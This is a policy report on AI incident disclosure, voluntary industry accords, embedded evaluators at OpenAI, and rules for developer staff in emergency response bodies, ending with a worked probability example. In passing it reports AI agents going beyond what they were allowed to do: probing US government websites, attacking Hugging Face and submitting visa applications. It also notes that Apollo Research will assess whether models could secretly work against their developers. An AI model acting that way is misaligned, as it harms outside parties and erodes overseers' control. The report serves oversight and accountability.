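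The government's visible response came later. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The White House signed a voluntary accord with six companies on 29 September and announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later.

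### Notice to Australia

Australia waited longer to be notified. The incident at a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, occurred in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the government on 10 September, and a hearing followed in October.

That wait consisted of two delays. For the first one to three months, nobody at OpenAI knew. Then the company knew but the government did not, for at least ten days and possibly as many as 40, depending on when in August OpenAI made the discovery. Better internal monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a reporting deadline would shorten the second.

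A developer can defend some of the second delay, because a hasty report may name the wrong system or frighten patients over nothing. But OpenAI had only half of the evidence. The government ran the portal and could have searched its own records for the rest as soon as it had a date to look for. It could not start until OpenAI called.

American agencies had a similar experience that summer. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported, and the company paused training of its latest models.

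### Two weeks of rumours

The third episode concerned encryption and involved no attack. Encryption protects data by forcing anyone without the key to solve a mathematical problem that is too hard for existing computers. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. A big enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could find them, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

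On 16 November 2026 Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers new results about lattices, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The company had found the results with unreleased versions of its Claude models. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also sent drafts to the US government before publishing.

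Meanwhile a more frightening story spread. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces it to 24 November, when Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" of a fast way to break RSA. He did not know how much to believe them and later struck out the comment. On 28 November an app developer claimed that an AI company had cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

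Early the next morning Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of a new group of cryptographers whose statement was "forthcoming". By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis then said that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not a hint.

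By 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was "intensively reviewing" the RSA claim, according to a Reuters report cited in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). At least in public, the BSI was investigating a rumour, while American officials had Anthropic's drafts, which did not concern RSA. That day an unnamed US government source told *New Scientist* that Anthropic's work was theoretical, according to *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic published its four papers that night and said they had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

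Several experts thought the company should have spoken sooner. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why "random folks like me" had to reassure people that cryptocurrencies were safe. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the companies' silence "a clown show". Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

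Two weeks was a reasonable time for specialists to check the mathematics, and if the result had been dangerous, publishing the method early could have helped attackers. That does not explain why Anthropic could not say in a sentence that its papers did not affect RSA. A better argument for silence is that a company that denies every false rumour reveals that a rumour is true the first time it declines to deny one. This was a real concern, because it soon emerged that AI companies had found something else.

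### Two official texts on 2 December

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks and breaks other countries' codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some encryption in current use. It said these discoveries and quantum computing together were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The agency urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

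The same day, the NSA joined the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in a second statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies had reached that view together with the technology companies involved, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

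The two texts do not strictly contradict each other. A threat can be significant without being immediate, particularly to secrets that must last for decades, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also allows for a threat that is immediate but narrow. The NSA was addressing people who guard military networks, while the joint statement was for everybody. Still, a bank's security chief who read both would have had trouble deciding how much to worry. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

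A US official said that the NSA's warning concerned a discovery other than those in Anthropic's lattice papers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Many readers had assumed that the agencies meant those papers. The official declined to say which companies had disclosed the discovery. The agencies did not name the affected encryption or say when they had learned of the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to the *Journal*.

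The NSA's technical guidance is some evidence against the worst rumour, that somebody had found a fast method of factoring, unless the agency was hiding what it knew. The guidance told operators to remove several cryptographic methods, some of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but none of these had been approved for national security systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe any of them as broken. It also allows RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded, which would be odd advice if somebody had found a fast way to factor. If an attack's running time grew as the cube of the key's length, for example, moving from 2,048 bits to 3,072 would make the attack take only about 3.4 times as long.

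Officials were less dependent on the companies here than they had been over Hugging Face. The NSA employs its own mathematicians, who can test a method for breaking a code without the inventor's help if they receive the method itself and not just a description of it. The public cannot tell which they received, or how much of the reassuring sentence came from the government's analysis and how much from the companies'.

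The companies had mixed incentives. A company that had alarmed the world's banks might face calls to stop such research, so it had reason to prefer mild wording. But a discovery that worries the NSA also advertises the model that made it, and firms that sell cloud computing can expect business from customers who need to upgrade. On the evening of 2 December, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle backed the government's guidance in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The two-sentence statement does not mention any discovery.

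Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, was more forthcoming. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal," he wrote, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report. He added that he could not yet give all the details. Cloudflare handles a large share of internet traffic, so there was good reason to tell it early. Two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, were still seeking information. They had requested a classified briefing from the agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI hours before Anthropic published its papers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

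What the government learns also depends on what the companies decide to look for. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet", The Information reported. The order lowers the chance of a leak or an accident, but if a weakness exists, somebody less willing to warn the government may find it instead. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, argues that searching for weaknesses with AI "is a must", so that defenders find them before adversaries do. On his view, Chen's order protects the public only if nobody else has a comparable model, which is unlikely to last.

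### The cryptographers' review group

The group whose website Weis had posted was the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members say they will assess new ways of breaking encryption and advise on how to disclose them. The cryptographers formed the group themselves and serve in a personal capacity, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026). No government convened it. When the group launched, its website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

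Most of the members named in press reports are university researchers, but several have commercial ties. Justin Thaler is a research partner at the venture capital firm a16z, which invests heavily in cryptocurrency, and Chris Peikert is chief scientific officer of Algorand, a blockchain company. At least one member works at IBM Research, and IBM helped develop both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as Mint's *Anthropic's AI research rattles encryption debate* points out. A cryptocurrency firm could lose a great deal if the public came to doubt its encryption, and IBM's reputation is tied to those standards. Early access to a result like this is also valuable because the result could move cryptocurrency prices.

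These interests did little harm to the group's assessment, which it published on the same day as Anthropic's papers. The assessment was most useful for explaining why an alarming formula was harmless in practice. The lattice problems behind the two standards are built from k blocks of size n. If k stays fixed, Anthropic's quantum algorithm needs roughly n^O(log n) steps. In both standards n is 256, so an official who ignored the "O" would work out 256^8, or 2^64, which is a modest number for modern computers. But the "O" leaves out a constant that multiplies the exponent. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that attacking the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

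The new method gains its advantage as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and increase k for greater strength. Using it against them would therefore take far more computation than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. The group still expected researchers to improve the method soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the strongest version each application can support and make their systems easy to change. It also urged NIST to approve alternatives based on other kinds of mathematics.

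Anyone could check that advice because Anthropic had published its papers. By 1 December, Cloudflare's researchers had separately concluded that the method would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists. IBM warned that later improvements could make the attack more effective, even though it had helped write the standards and might have been expected to play down any weakness in them. A reviewer's shares or employer matter much less when the mathematics is public.

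The reviewers could not check Anthropic's report that it had found no better way of attacking the same systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on "unstructured" lattices, which are less efficient but have fewer regularities to exploit. A failed search leaves no proof to inspect, and its value as evidence depends on how hard the company tried. The group still called the result meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. On 20 November, Peikert had asked AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. In its statement, the group similarly asked companies what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each.

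The group's published assessment covers only the lattice papers. The public has no independent review of the discovery behind the NSA's warning, only the judgment that the agencies reached with the companies.

### The accord's auditors and the incident reports

Anthropic had a lot to gain and little to lose by showing the government its lattice results. Developers have far less incentive to report that their own system has broken into someone else's, and voluntary arrangements are weakest in such cases.

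The Super Intelligence Force's planned answer is an early-warning system, which Emil Michael is building. In October the Force's four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that its first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The leaders' warning therefore carried no new penalty. If the early-warning system takes reports only from laboratories, it would have missed the first four days of the Hugging Face affair, when the victim knew more than the developer.

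The one-page White House accord is voluntary and asks companies for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mathur (2026) reports in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* that critics called it "grading your own homework". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and wrote weeks later that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. He wants governments to be able to block the training or release of a model. Such a law would apply to both Anthropic and its rivals.

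On 3 December the Force's members met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates, as CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly.
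- By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord.

The dates are close, which is an improvement on a one-page promise. But their order is awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they might use to judge a company. The companies will also choose their own auditors, which invites the leniency that credit rating agencies showed their clients before 2008. An auditor who reports to the board can still warn directors about a problem that managers would rather hide, but the government may not hear about it in time to act.

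### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company, with access to its models, data and staff. In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed its first such agreements, with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, described the terms and the reactions to them.

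| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the run; a broader second assessment is not yet agreed |
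| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The assessors will see material that outsiders normally don't, including unreleased models and training records. METR can study versions of a model saved at different stages of training, and logs of what the model did. If an official had received such material in July, the motive for the Hugging Face attack might have become clear much sooner.

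OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for cuts because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The rule on what Apollo learns in conversation is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that monitoring was switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so, which would tell readers that something was in dispute but perhaps not what it was.

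Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and called the four organisations good choices, but argued that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors stay only a short time, cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, described METR's scope as "extremely narrow" but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step.

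The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. They argued that the terms would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that just before he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised access like an employee's. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance over their dismissal, but the gap between Altman's pledge and the terms is visible without their testimony.

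The dismissals may matter more than the contracts. Mowshowitz reported that the stated reason was improper sharing of information during work with an outside safety group, and left open whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, employees who talk to the new assessors now have a reason to say as little as possible. Similarly, government officials at BP's headquarters had access to the building long before they were allowed into the important meetings.

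When OpenAI announced the terms, it argued that deep access has to be balanced against security and confidentiality. It said that the assessors had helped to design the procedures, that nobody had yet standardised such arrangements, and that the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord. The security argument has some support. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that the two companies were at or just below the third of five levels on a widely used scale of protection against hackers, though Reuters could not verify this. Every additional person with access to unreleased models is another target for a foreign intelligence service. But OpenAI already trusts its own employees with that access, so the argument is a better reason to vet the assessors than to keep them off Slack. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's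 chief science officer, called the same day for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, and gave Hugging Face as its example, but the first phase OpenAI agreed to covers a single training run. If OpenAI's agents attack someone else, METR may have to negotiate for the records afterwards, while officials wait for an answer.

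## Rules for developer staff in an AI emergency body, with a worked example

If an AI model causes serious harm, officials need the developer's records and staff from the company who can interpret them. Governments could settle the terms for both in advance. Several groups published plans for AI emergencies in 2025 and 2026, but these deal mostly with legal powers and staffing, and much less with how far to trust the company's staff.

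### Published proposals

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19 for the think tank Chatham House. They concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions. They therefore want public AI institutes such as AISI to receive formal crisis duties in advance. Conditions agreed beforehand would trigger emergency powers, such as demanding data quickly or temporarily restricting an AI system, and courts could review their use. Companies would set up trusted emergency channels to governments, and allied countries' institutes would form joint rapid-response teams.

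The paper recommends these powers because regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. According to the paper, the £100 million Britain first committed to its institute over two years is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. The recommendations on emergency powers and response teams don't cover whether a company's employee could join a team, or what would happen to that person's shares. The paper also advises the institutes to strengthen their networks in industry, which would bring in knowledge but also the kind of relationships that Kwak thought had made bank supervisors more lenient.

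*Building AI surge capacity* (2025), by the AI law research group LawAI, proposes a US reserve corps of AI experts from companies, universities and non-profits. The government would vet them in advance, because even the faster routes into federal employment routinely take three to six months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually takes at least six. It would train them together and call them up for days or weeks. Reservists would be special government employees, the status David Sacks held, so their companies could keep paying them.

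LawAI recognises that a company whose model is implicated in a crisis would gain from joining the response by limiting the damage to its reputation and perhaps avoiding liability. It suggests keeping reservists away from information or decisions that create a conflict of interest, and granting waivers case by case. If Congress opened an existing staff-exchange scheme to companies, it could bar their staff from policy decisions and rule-making. LawAI leaves to future research how ethics rules should change for people who hold shares in AI companies.

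LawAI's argument is weakest where it treats technical work as less open to abuse than policy work. Valuing AIG's assets was technical work, and so was judging whether the Gulf oil well had leaked. In both cases, checking the analysis was harder for officials than spotting a banker or oil executive trying to make policy would have been.

The reserve corps would also struggle to use the people who know the failed model best. The conflict-of-interest law that Sacks needed waivers from also covers an outside employer's finances, so an engineer at the company that built the model would need a waiver to investigate it as a reservist.

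Other proposals would leave officials less to learn in the first hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that developers announce in advance how they will test for dangerous abilities and which results will trigger stronger security. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that governments could base response plans and exercises on accident scenarios that companies have already worked out. Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam goes further and asks organisations to exchange their "if this, then that" plans, including how they would turn a warning into a decision. Officials who had read such a plan could at least notice when a company departed from it.

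The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports on a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. It recommends emergency powers with explicit thresholds and named leaders, tested in regular drills. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, bipartisan US legislation in 2026 raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. Such a power makes the choice of advisers more important, because a developer's engineers would be advising on whether to shut down their employer's product.

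### Seven rules for the room

The rules in the table are for that situation. Some adapt existing practice, and others are the author's own.

| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| Developer staff give evidence and analysis but do not decide | EMA and IARC practice, and LawAI's suggested bar on policy work |
| Officials hear at least two rival firms | The author's own, based on Exxon and Shell's part in the BP response |
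| The affected firm's staff leave before the choice | The EMA's expert-witness rule; applying it to AI is the author's own |
| A standing public team has its own access to models and records | Wilkinson and colleagues, with additions by the author |
| People file their interests and get clearance beforehand | LawAI; the on-call list for each model is the author's own |
| Nobody involved trades shares, and some work is off limits afterwards | The trading freeze is the author's own; US law already restricts former officials |
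| Anyone who did the analysis may dissent in writing | The author's own, prompted by criticism of SAGE's minutes |

**Developer staff should provide only evidence and analysis.** The company's engineers would report what the model did and explain what they think it means. The public team would write the list of options and ministers would choose, because engineers have no special knowledge of how to weigh a power cut against the risk of a cyberattack. The engineers may know of options that nobody else would think of, such as going back to an earlier version of the model, so they should describe everything the company could do and how long each step would take.

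In practice, it is hard to separate analysis from advice. An engineer who says that going back would take four days has nearly ruled it out. Officials can ask what steps the estimate includes, but they need someone who can tell whether those steps are real. The engineers should also appear as the company's witnesses instead of joining the government temporarily. That way they would need no waiver, and everyone would know whom they represent.

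Officials should consult at least two rival firms and have each answer in writing before it sees the others' replies. Engineers who have trained a similar model may know which failures that model's records tend to miss, much as BP's competitors saw risks at the Macondo well that BP had missed. Companies will resist showing competitors their models, but officials can often avoid the need by describing the symptoms and asking what the rivals would check. The Future Society suggests protecting companies from competition law when they share safety information, which would remove one reason for rivals to stay silent.

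But rivals have interests too. They could win customers if the government switched off a competitor's model, and they could fear that their own model would be next. Two rivals may agree only because they share that fear, so their evidence cannot replace the public team's.

The affected firm's staff would leave the room before the decision, after hearing the officials' summary of the facts and correcting any mistakes. One of them would stay on call, and officials would record any later question and its answer. With the staff gone, ministers and officials could say openly that they doubted the company, which is awkward in front of people whose help they will need the next morning.

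But the company may have to carry out the order, and if its engineers are absent, ministers could order something impossible. To guard against this, ministers can send the company a draft and give it an hour to say whether it can comply. The reply should cover only feasibility, so that the company can't reargue the decision. The official in charge should then send the final order in writing, so that nobody passes on a guess at what ministers want, as TEPCO's liaison did during the Fukushima accident.

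**A public team with its own access.** Steven Chu's scientists needed weeks to learn deepwater engineering, and an AI emergency may not leave that much time. A standing team would already know the main models. In an emergency, it should be able to run the model involved, read the records of what the model did and examine earlier versions. The team needs people, computing power and a legal right to the material. Hiring is harder because an institute pays far less than the companies it would be checking.

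The Future Society reports that giving public institutes such enforcement powers would undermine the friendly, voluntary relationship that leads developers to let them test models early. Its report recommends that the institutes supply the technical work while regulators enforce the rules. This would help, but companies will still know that an unwelcome finding can lead to an order, and some may share less in ordinary times. A legal right of access limited to declared emergencies seems a reasonable compromise. The team could practise on models that companies share voluntarily, and it would not depend on their goodwill in an emergency.

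A team that works with the same few companies every day may also come to share their outlook. Reservists from universities and non-profits could help challenge that outlook, provided they see the same material as the permanent staff.

**Interests and clearance beforehand.** Each developer would name a few people on call for each major model, and they would file their interests before an emergency. The file should include shares they have been promised but do not yet own, which the US ethics office already counts as a potential conflict from the day an employee is promised them. Officials should use the file to decide what each person may do, since experiments give little reason to think that disclosure alone helps listeners judge advice.

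Cost is a minor obstacle compared with delays and exclusions. A first Top Secret clearance costs the US government a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost roughly $1 million. Only US citizens can get a clearance, although immigrants make up a large share of the country's best AI researchers. Some researchers at AI companies told LawAI they would be less willing to serve in a scheme run by the Department of Homeland Security. A list drawn up in advance will also favour people whom officials already know, as SAGE's first invitations did. Officials should therefore remain free to question people who are not on it, in an unclassified session if necessary.

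Everyone who learns of the emergency in confidence, including officials and rival firms' staff, would stop dealing in the affected companies' shares from the first call until two trading days after the facts became public. LawAI doubts that many people would sell their shares to serve for a few days. Forced sales could also amount to insider dealing, as the New York Fed's ethics officer warned in 2008.

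Like the trading restriction on Bingham's firm, the ban leaves the interest in place, so the rules on who analyses and who decides have to deal with any bias.

US law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone else before the government on a specific matter they worked on. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interpret this so cautiously that they tell staff returning from government not to work on the same matter at all. At an AI company, that reading could stop engineers from repairing a fault they had just helped to find. Engineers should be free to return and fix it at once. But for six months they should not lobby the government about the emergency or work on projects that could use a rival's secrets. Officials should also limit how much of a rival's material engineers see, because nobody can check what a person remembers.

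**Dissent in writing.** Anyone who took part in the analysis could write a one-page dissent, which ministers would receive unedited with the main advice. The writer should estimate the danger and state what evidence would change that estimate. Jonathan Van-Tam's objection to giving a prime minister several conflicting opinions applies here, and some ministers would pick the one that suited them. But they can already find a convenient opinion by telephoning a friendly expert, and a written page at least leaves a record.

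Protecting an engineer who contradicts their employer will be harder. The Future Society recommends stronger whistleblower protection and voiding confidentiality agreements when companies use them to stop people reporting hazards to the authorities. The engineers most likely to know of a hidden fault also have the most to lose by reporting it, so this protection has to exist before an emergency.

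### A 48-hour example

One of LawAI's imaginary crises involves an AI model that guards part of the US power grid against cyberattacks. The model reports no problems, although operators see unexplained changes in power flow and notice that it has stopped flagging a familiar kind of intrusion attempt. LawAI's scenario suggests sabotage by a foreign state. Suppose instead that the model itself seems to be misbehaving, and its developer tells the government that it is safe to keep running. Ministers have 48 hours to decide whether to switch it off and leave the grid without its main defence.

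The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before anyone has heard the company's explanation, the public team puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. Ministers estimate that switching it off would cost £100 million and that leaving a dangerous model running would cost £1 billion. If the chance of danger is 10%, the expected cost of leaving it on is 10% of £1 billion, or £100 million, the same as the cost of switching it off. Ministers should therefore switch it off if the chance is above 10%.

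In the first six hours, officials order the company to preserve its records and every saved version of the model. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal posted on a forum, recommends doing this before anyone's preferred explanation can become the official account. The trading ban begins, and the company's on-call engineers start giving evidence.

At hour 12 the company's expert says the model is safe. Suppose that experts in this position say "safe" 95% of the time when a model is safe and 60% of the time when it is dangerous. They can be wrong without lying, because people who built a system often overlook the problems it wasn't designed to handle, and they have good reason to hope it works.

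In 1,000 emergencies like this one, the model would be dangerous in 200 and safe in 800. The company's expert would say "safe" in 120 of the dangerous cases (60% of 200) and 760 of the safe ones (95% of 800), or 880 in all. The chance of danger when the expert says "safe" is therefore 120 ÷ 880, or 13.6%, which is lower than the original 20% but still above the ministers' threshold.

An independent expert from the public team knows the model less well, and says "safe" 80% of the time when the model is safe and 30% of the time when it is dangerous. The expert would therefore say "safe" in 640 safe cases and 60 dangerous ones, so an independent "safe" alone would reduce the chance of danger to 60 ÷ 700, or 8.6%.

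The company's expert is right more often, in 840 of the 1,000 cases against 780 for the independent expert, but much of that record comes from calling safe models safe. If ministers chose the expert who was right more often, they would choose the one whose "safe" verdict is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

The independent expert needs until hour 36. If ministers had to act at hour 12 on the company's word alone, they would switch the model off, since 13.6% is above their threshold. Instead, they can use the kind of temporary restriction that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, letting the model monitor the grid but not change any settings. This reduces the harm it can do while they wait, though it may also weaken the defence.

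If the two experts' errors are independent, the 1,000 cases divide as follows.

| Company's expert | Independent expert | Dangerous cases | Safe cases | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | "Safe" | 36 | 608 | 5.6% |
| "Safe" | "Dangerous" | 84 | 152 | 35.6% |
| "Dangerous" | "Safe" | 24 | 32 | 42.9% |
| "Dangerous" | "Dangerous" | 56 | 8 | 87.5% |

The 36 is 200 × 60% × 30%, and the 608 is 800 × 95% × 80%. Ministers should leave the model on only if both experts say "safe". The second opinion is well worth the wait. The independent expert agrees in 644 of the 880 cases in which the company says "safe", so ministers avoid a needless or at least doubtful shutdown nearly three-quarters of the time. The drawback is that they also leave the model on in the 36 cases in which both experts are wrong.

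Between hours 36 and 46, officials compare the two rivals' written answers with the independent expert's checks and collect any dissents. The company's staff correct any factual errors in the summary, then leave. If the other evidence hasn't raised new doubts, ministers can decide by hour 48 to keep the model running under close watch.

### If both experts use the company's data

The 5.6% figure depends on the experts making unrelated mistakes. They won't if the independent expert works only from records that the company selected, or if the company's monitoring failed to record the relevant events.

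At worst, the independent expert repeats what the company's expert says, so the second "safe" adds no information and the chance of danger stays at 13.6%. In a milder case, the independent expert is as accurate as before but misses a danger only when the company's expert has missed it too. Both experts then miss all 60 of the independent expert's missed dangers, and the chance of danger is 60 ÷ 668, or 9.0%.

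A more realistic case falls between these. Suppose that in half of the 200 dangerous cases, the company's records contain no trace of the problem, so the experts react as they would to a safe model. The company's expert says "safe" in 95 of those 100 cases, and the independent expert agrees in 80% of the 95, or 76. In the other 100 cases, the records do show the problem. The company's expert misses it in 25, which keeps that expert's overall miss rate at 60%, and the independent expert also misses it in 30% of those 25, or about 8. Both experts therefore say "safe" in about 84 dangerous cases and, as before, in 608 safe ones, so the chance that a model they both call safe is dangerous is 84 ÷ 692, or 12.1%.

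| How the independent expert gets the evidence | Chance of danger after two "safe" answers |
|---|---|
| Own tests, with separate errors | 5.6% |
| Misses only dangers that the company's expert also misses | 9.0% |
| Company's records, with no trace of the problem in half the dangerous cases | 12.1% |
| Repeats the company's expert | 13.6% |

Ministers would leave the model on in the first two cases and intervene in the other two, even though two experts have said "safe" in all four. It therefore matters a great deal whether the public team can run the model and collect its own evidence. A more distinguished expert reading the same records would not solve the problem.

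The result also depends on the other assumptions. With a starting chance of 30% and separate errors, two "safe" answers would lower the chance to 9.2%, just below the threshold. If ministers thought a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as a shutdown, their threshold would be 5%, and they should switch the model off even at 5.6%. Engineers can help estimate the danger, but it is for ministers to decide how much harm the public should risk to avoid a shutdown.

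### When the company says its own model is dangerous

If the company's expert had said "dangerous" at hour 12, ministers would have had much stronger evidence. The expert says this in 80 of the 200 dangerous cases and in only 40 of the 800 safe ones, so the chance of danger rises from 20% to 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit a second-hand statement because it was so damaging to the speaker that he or she would probably not have made it unless it was true.

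Officials should therefore treat a warning from the company as enough to justify restricting the model immediately, but seek a second opinion on any reassurance. An engineer's written dissent from the company's reassurance deserves similar weight to a company warning, because the engineer risks their job by writing it.

This is also a reason to hear the company even when the independent expert is better at finding danger. If ministers have heard only the independent expert, who says "safe", the chance of danger is 8.6% and they leave the model on. If the company's expert then says "dangerous", the chance rises to 42.9%.

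Such warnings could easily lose their value if governments punish the companies that give them. Suppose that heavy penalties made the company's expert warn in only 20% of dangerous cases instead of 40%. A "safe" from that expert would then reduce the chance of danger only from 20% to 17.4% (160 ÷ 920). The Future Society also reports concern that punitive rules discourage companies from disclosing incidents, but adds that purely voluntary reporting misses serious harm. Penalizing late or false reports and treating prompt ones more leniently would give a company less reason to hide a problem.

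A company's warning can serve its own interest. A developer that announces a dangerous ability may also be advertising a powerful model, as with the encryption discoveries of 2026, or blaming a customer for the developer's own mistake. A rival's warning about someone else's model may win the rival business. Suppose a rival says "dangerous" 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and 40% of the time when it is safe. Its warning would raise the chance of danger only from 20% to 36% (180 ÷ 500), but if it said "safe" the chance would fall to 4% (20 ÷ 500). Here the rival's reassurance goes against its interest, unless the rival fears that a shutdown would set a precedent for its own models.

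Nobody has measured these rates for AI experts. The twice-yearly exercises that LawAI suggests for its reserve corps could provide rough estimates if organisers planted known faults in some of the models and scored each expert's answers. This scoring is this report's suggestion, and it would be slow to produce reliable numbers. If a company's experts missed 12 of 20 faults, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The experts might also be more candid in an exercise, when their shares and jobs aren't at risk, so the scores would probably make the company's reassurances look more reliable than they would be in a real emergency.
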